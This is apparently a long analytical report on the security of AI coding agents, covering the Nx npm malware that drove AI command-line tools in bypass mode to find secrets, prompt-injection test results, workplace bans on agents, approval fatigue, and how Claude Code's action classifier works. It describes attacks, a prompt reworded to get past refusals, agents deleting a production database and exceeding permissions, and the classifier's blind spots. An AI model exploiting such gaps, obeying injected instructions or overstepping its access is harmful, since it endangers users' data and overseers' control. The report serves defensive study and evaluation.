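On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious versions stayed up for just over five hours. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for and steal data.

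According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attacker had obtained Nx's npm publishing token through a vulnerable automated workflow on GitHub. On each victim's machine, the malware collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm. It also checked whether the Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tool was installed. If it found one, it started the agent in bypass mode and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets. The malware then published what it had gathered in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

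Some victims may not have known they were running Nx code, because the malware often ran through an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor (The Hacker News, 2025).

The malware was already running as the user, so the agents gave it no new permissions. They did give it a flexible way to search the disk, using the victim's own installed software and model account. Without bypass mode, an approval prompt would have stopped the search or alerted the user. Wiz suggests that using an agent may also have helped the malware avoid detection while making it less reliable.

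The attacker's use of the agents was very unreliable. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents, but some of these had no working login or credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and it refused more often when the attacker reworded the prompt to mention penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini stayed within the project folder by default. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

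The AI search stole data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files that these searches exposed. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets from over 1,700 users, so the malware's ordinary code collected most of them. These figures reflect the agents of August 2025, and a current agent would be much better at finding the right files if it complied with the request.

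Attackers did the most damage with the stolen GitHub tokens. Almost 90% of the tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the published secrets. Attackers used them to make public over 6,700 private projects belonging to at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands more working credentials in those projects.

The data went to GitHub, which most developers' computers have to contact every day. An egress allowlist that simply permitted GitHub would not have stopped the transfer.

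### How often does prompt injection work?

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to measure this in July 2026. Trajectory wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see beforehand, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, an automated check replaces most approval prompts. Bypass mode and Full Access let the agent act without that check.

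| Models | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% by the usual statistical standard. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.996 to the power of 720, or about 6%.

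Even that limit is too low, because the attempts were not independent. A model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again, so we learn much less from ten repeats than from ten different attacks. If all ten repeats of a scenario always turned out the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and zero successes would be compatible with a success rate as high as about 4%. The true limit lies between the earlier limit and 4%.

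These results also don't establish how much protection auto mode adds for Claude. If the bypass average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance. Nearly all of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models themselves. The automated check clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing successful attacks by about two-thirds.

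Trajectory had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than against any model in the table. The comparison between the models in the table is therefore reasonable, though perhaps not perfectly even, since Anthropic could have trained its newer models to correct the older one's weaknesses. A real attacker, however, can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current model. According to an analysis cited by Jha and colleagues, reported defences are overstated because researchers often test them with isolated attacks that don't adapt.

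The comparison with OpenAI has other limits. Trajectory gave both agents its own browser tools, so the test didn't include the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

In OpenAI's own tests from August 2026, hostile instructions in content the agent processed succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for two other versions of the model were 3.32% (Terra) and 2.94% (Luna). Attacks typed directly into the conversation succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the likelihood of a real breach. OpenAI used a different set of attacks from Trajectory, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Trajectory's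 figures.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomed Anthropic's results but asked for more independent confirmation. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a package's documentation tells the agent to fetch test files with a second package that is malware. The instruction would look like thousands of legitimate ones.

Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher experienced in prompt injection, had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026). The attack tricks Claude Code into running downloaded code without noticing a hostile file that the code will load. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time.

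Opus 5 was one of the models with no failures in Trajectory's test. That is compatible with Rehberger's result, because Trajectory measured an average over a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger, like a real attacker, needed to find only one that worked.

Attackers can also try more than once. At a success rate of 5.83%, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed at least once in twelve independent attempts. At 0.4%, the same odds take more than 170 attempts, which is still not many for an attacker who can put the same text in a popular package or on a busy website. Injection made up less than 1% of the risky findings in Pluto Security's data, but that figure reflects how often attacks turn up, not how often they succeed once an agent has read them.

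*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues from this history that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and enforce limits outside it. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always find a way past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The low rates for recent Claude models are some evidence against this, while Rehberger's attack is evidence for it. A developer deciding which passwords to leave within an agent's reach has to plan for the possibility that the conjecture is right.

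## Why not simply ban these agents?

An organisation could avoid many of these losses by forbidding employees to run agents on their work computers. Some security specialists advise against this because they expect employees to keep using agents in secret. Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025) made this argument for Google Cloud's Office of the CISO (chief information security officer) in *Blocking shadow agents won’t work. Here’s a more secure way forward*. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, made the same argument in July 2026. Both companies sell agents and would lose business if their customers banned them, so each premise of the argument is worth testing separately.

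### The argument for managing agents

Shadow adoption is employees' use of tools that their organisation has not approved and may not know about. The argument that a ban would mainly produce more of it goes roughly like this:

1. Employees already use agents, with or without permission.
2. Agents help enough with the work that many employees would keep using them after a ban.
3. A ban is hard to enforce, partly because people can install many agents without administrator rights.
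4. Hidden use leaves the employer with no logs and no way to switch the agent off.
5. Supervised use therefore carries less risk than a ban.

The four premises are not enough to support the conclusion. A ban might persuade most employees to stop, leaving only a few hidden users, while allowing agents would add users who would never have broken a rule to use one.

### How many employees already use agents?

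Many employees use AI tools without permission, but survey estimates of how many vary widely. 1Password's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), based on an online survey of 5,200 desk workers in six countries, put the share at 25% in the United States and 30% in Singapore. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reported two-thirds. Three days later, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reported two-thirds, this time for office workers who secretly use tools their employer has banned. The two articles may describe the same survey.

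Part of the gap may come from wording. An "unapproved" tool can be one that nobody has ruled on, and using it is a much smaller step than defying a ban. These surveys also asked about AI tools in general, so pasting a paragraph into a chatbot counts, even though it gives the chatbot no access to the employee's computer.

The evidence on agents themselves is thinner. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 92% of the executives surveyed said their organisation made widespread or moderate use of autonomous agents. But Okta sells software for managing logins, the executives were giving their impressions, and their companies may well have approved the use they described.

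*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from the records of Nudge Security, which monitors companies' online services. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The figures cover only those organisations, so they can't show how common agents are. They count agents that employees build inside services such as project trackers and customer databases, not agents on laptops.

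The most relevant figure for local agents comes from Token Security, another security vendor, which found unauthorised OpenClaw installations at 22% of its enterprise customers. The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk* reports this figure but misstates it in the headline as a share of installations. A large company counts towards the 22% even if only one employee has installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw had a claimed user base of more than three million worldwide by the time Gulf News published *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats*. Krebs on Security, an independent news site, describes such assistants as increasingly popular with developers and IT workers.

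Dashlane, which sells a password manager, surveyed 800 IT and security leaders and 3,000 workers in the United States, Britain and France. Its *Misplaced Trust* warns that many IT teams don't know employees are giving agents access to work accounts. In the company's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026), 72% of businesses reported a security incident in the past year related to agents' credentials or access. That figure isn't evidence for banning agents or for allowing them, since an approved agent can cause an incident as easily as a hidden one.

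The first premise is therefore safe to assume for AI tools in general and plausible for local agents at companies with developers, but it may be false at a particular company. Token Security reported no unauthorised use of OpenClaw at nearly four-fifths of its customers, and a ban is less risky for an employer with no hidden agents.

### How much do agents help with the work?

Chuvakin and Kaganovich cite a study of 4,867 software developers in which those using an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks per week, made 13.55% more code updates and compiled their code 38.38% more often. But a coding assistant is not necessarily an agent, and the tools have changed a great deal since the study. Counts of tasks and updates also don't measure quality, and a developer who compiles more often might be making faster progress or fixing more errors.

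Clinton's more recent figure is that by July 2026, more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic came from an internal agent that staff call on in their chat channels. This share doesn't measure productivity either, because people might otherwise have written much of the code themselves. It does suggest that Anthropic's engineers would be reluctant to give the agent up.

However, that agent works in temporary virtual machines (simulated computers) kept apart from Anthropic's production keys and accounts, not on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's permissions. A person also reviews its code before anything goes live. Anthropic's example therefore supports using agents, but not letting them run as the user. A company could ban local agents, offer one like this instead, and keep much of the benefit.

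The second premise may depend more on what employees believe than on what a study would measure. Someone convinced that an agent saves an hour a day has a motive to evade a ban whether or not it does. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, McKerchar, CISO of the security vendor Sophos, sees clear demand in the rapid spread of a small open-source project that can be expensive to run. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) describes users buying Mac Mini computers specifically for OpenClaw.

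But people who enjoy using agents at home may not be willing to risk their jobs to use them at work. Many of OpenClaw's attractions, such as checking in for flights and controlling smart-home devices, have little to do with work. The employees most likely to defy a ban are probably those whose daily output depends on agents. In most companies those are developers, who also tend to have the most valuable credentials.

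### Can an employer enforce a ban?

Companies usually keep staff from installing software by withholding administrator rights. This works for programs that change shared parts of the system. But an ordinary account can normally save a program in its own folders and run it from there, so staff can run an agent without administrator rights.

Application allowlisting, a stricter control, lets a computer run only the programs on a list. It suits an accounts department that uses the same dozen programs every day. It is much harder to use on a developer's laptop, because developers constantly write and run new programs, and because many harnesses are scripts that run inside tools developers need anyway, such as Python or Node.js. Pluto Security found that many people running coding agents are not developers, so allowlisting could still cover a good part of the problem.

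Chuvakin and Kaganovich write that "Blocking agents doesn't work", and mock the use of 1990s technology such as firewalls to block them. Later they make a weaker claim, saying that blocking earlier AI tools often increased shadow use and that they "presume" the same will happen with agents. They offer no data on agents, and their three examples of what can go wrong are hypothetical. They wrote two months before OpenClaw appeared, and noted that the threat of shadow agents had not yet materialised.

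Security chiefs still disagreed about blocking agents after OpenClaw arrived. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security, quoted in Muncaster's *Agentic Threats* (2026), calls an outright block "not a scalable strategy" because developers will find ways around it. McKerchar of Sophos thinks most organisations with reasonably mature controls should be able to block OpenClaw. Sophos had already searched its customers' computers for the program and added a detection for it, so McKerchar has some experience of blocking and a commercial interest in it.

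Both may be right, since they are describing different employees. A search for OpenClaw will catch someone who installs the standard version out of curiosity, but a determined developer can modify the software to avoid detection. By June 2026 there were more than 47,000 forks, or separate copies that developers can customise, and the original had changed its name twice. Microsoft published searches for all three names, "openclaw", "moltbot" and "clawdbot", but a fork that used none of them could go undetected. A ban that stopped nine out of ten casual users would still remove a lot of risk.

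Banning agents on laptops can also push people towards agents that run elsewhere. Markovic explains that an agent built into a project tracker or customer database doesn't run on a company device, so security software on the laptop can't detect it. Employees typically connect an AI service to a work account by clicking "allow". Data then passes between the two services without crossing the company's network.

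Employers can fairly easily keep employees from connecting their own agents to work accounts, because the employer controls the accounts. Microsoft recommends requiring an administrator's consent before an outside app can receive sensitive permissions. With that setting on, an employee who clicks "allow" sends the administrator a request instead of granting the app access to the mailbox. The employer can't stop anyone from running OpenClaw on a Mac Mini at home, but it can stop that machine from logging in to work systems. Employees could still copy work out by hand, a problem that long predates agents.

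The third premise holds best for developers, then, and much less well for everyone else.

### Does hidden use really leave no trace?

Clinton writes that shadow adoption has "zero telemetry and generally no off switch", where telemetry means the records that software automatically sends about its own activity. That is a fair description of an agent on a home computer under a personal account, but it goes too far for a company laptop. Endpoint security software, which watches each machine for suspicious activity, records the programs that start there, approved or not. If it finds a hidden agent, the security team can disconnect the laptop from the network and disable the employee's logins.

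Approving an agent doesn't guarantee good records either. Nudge Security warns that "Your logs show the employee, not the agent", so an investigator can't easily tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. Clinton acknowledges that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, does not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs, and that customers have to set up a separate stream of activity data. Cowork does have a single switch that disables its connectors for all users, including in sessions already under way.

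Permitting agents gives an employer the chance to set up logs and an off switch, but someone still has to do it. In a 2025 breach that Markovic recalls, companies had themselves granted access to Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft. Attackers stole the resulting access tokens and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records. Companies often leave such tokens active long after people stop using the tool.

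### When is supervised use safer than a ban?

The conclusion depends on four quantities. Suppose that after a ban *h* employees go on using agents in secret, and that each exposes the company to an average expected loss of *a* per year. Under supervision *u* employees use agents, each with an expected loss of *b*. Supervision carries less risk than a ban when

*u* × *b* < *h* × *a*, or equivalently *b*/*a* < *h*/*u*.

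Suppose that 80 people in a company of 100 would use an approved agent. If 25 kept using agents after a ban, about the share of American workers using unapproved tools in 1Password's survey, then *h*/*u* would be 25/80, or about 0.31. Supervision would then be less risky than a ban only if it cut the risk per user by more than 69%. If 67 kept using them, in line with the two-thirds reported in June 2026, a cut of just over 16% would be enough. The result depends heavily on how many people would ignore a ban. Vendors' surveys suggest anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds, but none of them measured what people do after a ban on agents.

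Neither Google's nor Anthropic's article estimates these quantities or compares companies that banned agents with companies that allowed them. A good comparison would be difficult because researchers would have to look for hidden use in the same way at both kinds of company. They would also have to account for the likelihood that companies with strict security are more inclined to ban agents and better at preventing incidents anyway.

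Agents still pose some risk under supervision. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that agents in companies often exceed their intended permissions in routine operation. The survey was commissioned by Zenity, which sells security for agents. Clinton, who has the opposite commercial interest, agrees that saying yes without controls "produces incidents".

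The inequality leaves out the value of the agents' work, which favours allowing them. It also treats a thousand small losses as equivalent to one enormous loss of the same total. A company that could not survive the theft of its customer database should give that risk more weight than its average loss suggests, and may reasonably prefer a ban even if supervised use has the lower expected loss.

### The case for a ban

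Microsoft's Defender security researchers write in their guidance on OpenClaw that for most environments, "the appropriate decision may be not to deploy it". They advise companies to treat the program as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and to keep it off standard personal and work computers. They assume that an agent that can browse the web and install extensions will eventually process something malicious, and OpenClaw has few built-in controls to limit the damage.

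Microsoft does set conditions for organisations that want to evaluate OpenClaw anyway:

- run it on a virtual machine or separate computer that nobody uses for daily work
- give it accounts that exist only for its purpose, with few privileges
- let it see no sensitive data
- check its saved instructions for changes, and reinstall it regularly.

An OpenClaw that met these conditions would be reasonably safe but not much use as a personal assistant, because it couldn't read its owner's mail or files. McKerchar similarly writes that even organisations with a large appetite for risk and deep expertise will find it hard to make OpenClaw safe while keeping any productivity value.

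The argument for managing agents has a serious problem because it assumes that a supervised version can be both safe enough to approve and useful enough to satisfy employees. If the safe version is useless, the people who wanted the useful one will run it in secret, and the company will be paying for supervision without preventing unapproved use.

A second reason for a ban is that agents can do damage faster than companies can respond. Clinton cites research by the Ponemon Institute, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. Clinton argues that companies should therefore build security teams that can respond in minutes. A company without such a team could approve agents and log everything they do, but still lose its data and have only a record of how it happened.

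A ban can also be temporary. An employer who waits six months loses only what agents would have added in that time, whereas a leak of customer data can't be undone. During the delay, vendors fix flaws and other companies discover which controls work. Clinton objects that "Waiting for zero risk means waiting forever", and that companies which practise on low-risk agents now will be ready for more powerful ones. That is a good answer to an employer who demands perfect safety, but not to one who is waiting for something specific, such as a version of the tool that runs under its own account.

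Microsoft's advice covers only agents that an organisation hosts itself. Microsoft contrasts these with managed assistants, whose provider maintains and updates the software. It sells managed assistants, as well as the security products its guidance recommends. Its reasoning about OpenClaw is sound regardless of what it sells, but gives little support to a ban on agents in general.

### Official warnings and company bans

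Several authorities issued warnings about OpenClaw in early 2026. The research firm Gartner called its security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard. On 12 February the Dutch data protection authority issued a formal warning about OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, citing dangers such as data breaches, account takeovers and remote access by outsiders (PPC Land, *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*). It told users and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems (MLex, *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns*, 2026). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a statement about the same risks, which CUHK, a local university, passed on to its users in *Beware of agentic AI security risks*.

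Some large employers went further, according to the security company Adversa AI. It reports that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot banned OpenClaw from their corporate networks, that Meta followed in mid-February after an internal incident, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon soon did the same. China's industry ministry barred OpenClaw from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies, while the authorities subsidised it for private companies. A state can want its private sector to experiment while keeping the experiments away from bank records, so the Chinese policy has some logic, although Adversa AI presents it as conflicted.

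If Adversa AI's account is right, Google restricted OpenClaw internally within months of its security advisers telling customers that blocking doesn't work. The two positions are compatible if the advice is about agents in general and the restriction covers only one product. But neither a warning nor an announced ban shows that employees complied.

Later advice put more emphasis on how to use OpenClaw. In May 2026 Gartner, which had called OpenClaw's risks unacceptable, offered a Chinese-language webinar on the security risks of agents and OpenClaw, *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026). Its topics included how to use OpenClaw safely, and its description mentioned companies starting trials and growing demand from employees. Offering the webinar didn't amount to withdrawing the earlier warning, but Gartner was now also addressing clients who intended to use OpenClaw.

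In an answer to members of parliament, the Dutch government cited the authority's warning and discussed two European laws (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The AI Act requires makers of AI models with high-impact capabilities to identify and reduce systemic risks, and the government said that extensive autonomy could contribute to such risks. The Digital Services Act, which the government called possibly relevant, places duties on very large platforms and search engines. These duties fall on technology companies, so an employer still has to decide for itself whether to allow OpenClaw.

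### Banning one product

Bans on a single product are the easiest to justify and enforce. The security team knows what to look for and can point to particular flaws, such as the one that let a malicious web page take over OpenClaw. Employees also lose less if another tool can do the job.

Most of the specialists, including those who favour blocking, stress that companies should offer an approved alternative. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, another vendor, told Muncaster that companies should sort the OpenClaw installations they find into approved, tolerated with guardrails, and denied. She said any denial should be narrow and come with an approved way to do the same work. McKerchar recommends publishing a list of safe AI tools and giving people a way to try new ones, because a plain "no" frustrates people and leads them to break the rules.

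There is some evidence that approved alternatives draw people away from unapproved tools. Netskope, a security vendor, found that the share of French employees using AI rose from 43% to 69% in a year. According to *69 % des salariés français utilisent l'IA*, companies steadily reduced the risks of shadow AI over the same period by encouraging staff to move from personal accounts to tools the company manages. The study covers AI tools in general, not agents specifically, and without a comparison group it can't show how much the managed tools contributed to the reduction in risk.

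The alternative also has to be quick to obtain. Clinton says most shadow adoption happens because people go around the security team when official approval takes too long. Someone who can install OpenClaw in an afternoon is unlikely to wait three months for an approved tool. At Anthropic, compliance staff who are not engineers have built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team can see them.

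Software companies have noticed the demand. The Information reports that Nvidia, Perplexity and Genspark have been developing or launching versions of OpenClaw, or rivals to it, that they present as safer for companies. Genspark's runs on a virtual computer in the cloud, so malware the agent downloads should damage only that machine and not the employee's laptop. But if the employee logs the agent in to the company's email, a hijacked agent can still read and send mail.

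### Banning a mode or a type of data

An employer can also permit agents but forbid particular uses, such as running in bypass mode, handling customer records or holding production passwords. The Dutch authority recommends one such restriction, keeping agents off sensitive systems. A partial ban leaves employees most of the benefit of agents, so they have less reason to evade it.

In one of Google's hypothetical cases, a sales director connects a consumer email agent to all his accounts, and it puts a client's confidential restructuring plans into a message. In another, a marketing manager has an agent collect personal details about customers, including their health and politics, in breach of the company's privacy policy. A rule against giving consumer agents client or customer data would have covered both cases without affecting a colleague who uses an agent to tidy up spreadsheets.

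Whether such a ban works depends on where the employer enforces it. Clinton recommends removing the forbidden action from the agent's tools. An administrator of Claude Cowork, for example, can let a connector search and read but not delete, or draft emails but not send them. The employee then can't grant the permission even by mistake.

But Clinton warns that Claude Code and Anthropic's browser agent have more freedom. An agent with no "delete" action in its connector could still delete a production resource through an engineer's logged-in browser or command-line tool. So if a local agent runs as its user, the systems that receive its commands have to enforce the ban, as Crane concluded after the PocketOS deletion.

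### Banning all agents

A total ban requires the most work from an employer, and it has become harder to define. Nudge Security found agents on 15 platforms, many of which companies had bought for other reasons. Its chief technology officer, Jaime Blasco, notes that a company's project tracker, customer database and chat tool now each let an employee build an agent that acts continuously with that employee's access. An employer that wants no agents has to switch these features off in every service it uses and watch for new ones.

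A ban can work where the employer controls nearly everything the staff use. A bank's payments office, for example, might allow only approved programs on its computers, block outside apps from work accounts unless an administrator consents, and keep personal devices off the payment system. The staff follow set procedures and would gain little from an agent, while a single wrong transfer could be very expensive. Few of them would have both the motive and the means to evade the ban.

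A total ban at a software company would probably stop the cautious employees, while the determined ones would use agents secretly, with production credentials. Developers there can run any program they like, believe that agents make them faster, and may have colleagues elsewhere who use agents every day. If the company can't yet supervise agents on its laptops, it would do better to forbid local agents for a fixed period and offer an agent that runs on a separate machine with its own limited accounts.

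## Can approvals, by a person or a second model, stop dangerous actions?

Until 2026, it was the user's job to approve or refuse a coding agent's risky actions. A second model can now do this instead, and in August Anthropic began making that the default in Claude Code.

### How closely people read approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Even careful users would approve most prompts, because most concern harmless commands. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do read some of what it shows them. The two rates aren't fully comparable, though, because people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, while few have a preference about a routine command such as listing files.

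Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which is more informative than Pluto Security's count of organisations. About 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written standing rules that allow certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which lets the agent do almost anything.

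OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority let Codex run every command beginning with "python". One person's settings allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one type without looking closely. The share was 21% for reading secrets and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

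Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample is not representative and the answers are self-reported, but few respondents had a motive to exaggerate their carelessness.

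Code may be easier to review because the reviewer can see what will change. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without scrutiny. Most approval prompts show less, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the typical one as a raw command on a single line. A prompt can also misdescribe what it approves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a routine-looking command may run any code hidden in a script.

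Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants weighed an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Time pressure also affected how closely they checked. A "don't ask again" button treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference. The researchers warn against tools doing this, since repeated approvals may only show that the user is tired.

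### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

To measure how often people approve dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which didn't run either way.

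The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, well below the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6%. The commands it missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too.

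The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the code was not theirs and a wiped folder would not have hurt them. Someone approving a command on her own company's database might read it more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between people, because testers who click through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic sells the classifier, commissioned the comparison and published the result. The test suited the classifier in one respect. The dangerous commands were swapped in from outside, so they probably had little to do with the tester's request, and a model that compares the two would detect the mismatch. The test also used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked. Still, people would have had to do more than six times better to match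 the classifier, and it is hard to believe that working on their own code would make that much difference after 50 prompts.

### People with nothing else to do

People did much better in an independently funded experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped.

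The conditions were far more favourable than in Anthropic's test. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, each prompt described its action in plain language, supervising was the participants' only task, and nobody saw as many as 50 prompts. Some of the approvals were also reasonable. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

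A second group saw prompts for only the ten actions that a model had flagged as needing a decision. The model flagged all seven out-of-bounds actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. If the model had blocked all ten flagged actions itself, it would have stopped those seven and three that the task required. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people stricter, although both numbers are small compared with the number of prompts in a day of coding.

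People in a third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared. They approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about and blocked about 40% of all out-of-bounds actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable. Still, the result suggests that writing rules helps only if they allow or forbid actions in advance.

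### How an action classifier decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, an action passes through up to three checks:

1. **Rules.** The harness first compares the action with fixed rules. A user's "deny" rule stops it and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Most file reading, and most editing inside the project folder, needs no further check. Auto mode sets aside "allow" rules broad enough to run any code, such as the common one for Python.
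2. **A fast filter.** Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier. It gives a one-word answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
3. **A reasoned check.** If the fast filter objects, the classifier looks at the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The action runs if the second answer is favourable.

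When the classifier blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

The classifier works from a written policy, which in March listed more than twenty kinds of action to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage and searching for usable credentials. The policy treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise a batch deletion like the one in Anthropic's incident log. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives a longer list, which also includes deleting a data store that Claude did not create and the user did not name. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, but the agent was Cursor, which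 did not have this classifier.

In the original design, the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also doesn't see what the tools return, which is where an attacker's hidden instructions would normally be. If a hijacked agent tries to send a password file to an unknown address, the classifier can reject the transfer without having read the web page that contained the instructions. A separate check scans the text that the agent reads and warns the agent about suspected injections.

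Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also saw the agent's messages and the tools' output, it did worse on overreaching actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Leaving out the tools' output deprives the classifier of useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list of the user's own jobs or guessed. Anthropic has since added some context, including the state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude. Including `CLAUDE.md` may also add risk, because a stranger's project can contain its own version of the file.

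The classifier also reads limits that the user sets in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation each time to find them, so a limit can be lost when the conversation is compacted, as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a "deny" rule.

### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March 2026. The middle column shows what they would have been if the fast filter had decided alone.

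| Test | Fast filter only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but its reasoning also leads it to allow some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught. Anthropic accepted these misses because an agent that stopped for one harmless action in twelve would be tiresome to use, and its users might return to bypass mode.

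The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier could do better or worse on those cases.

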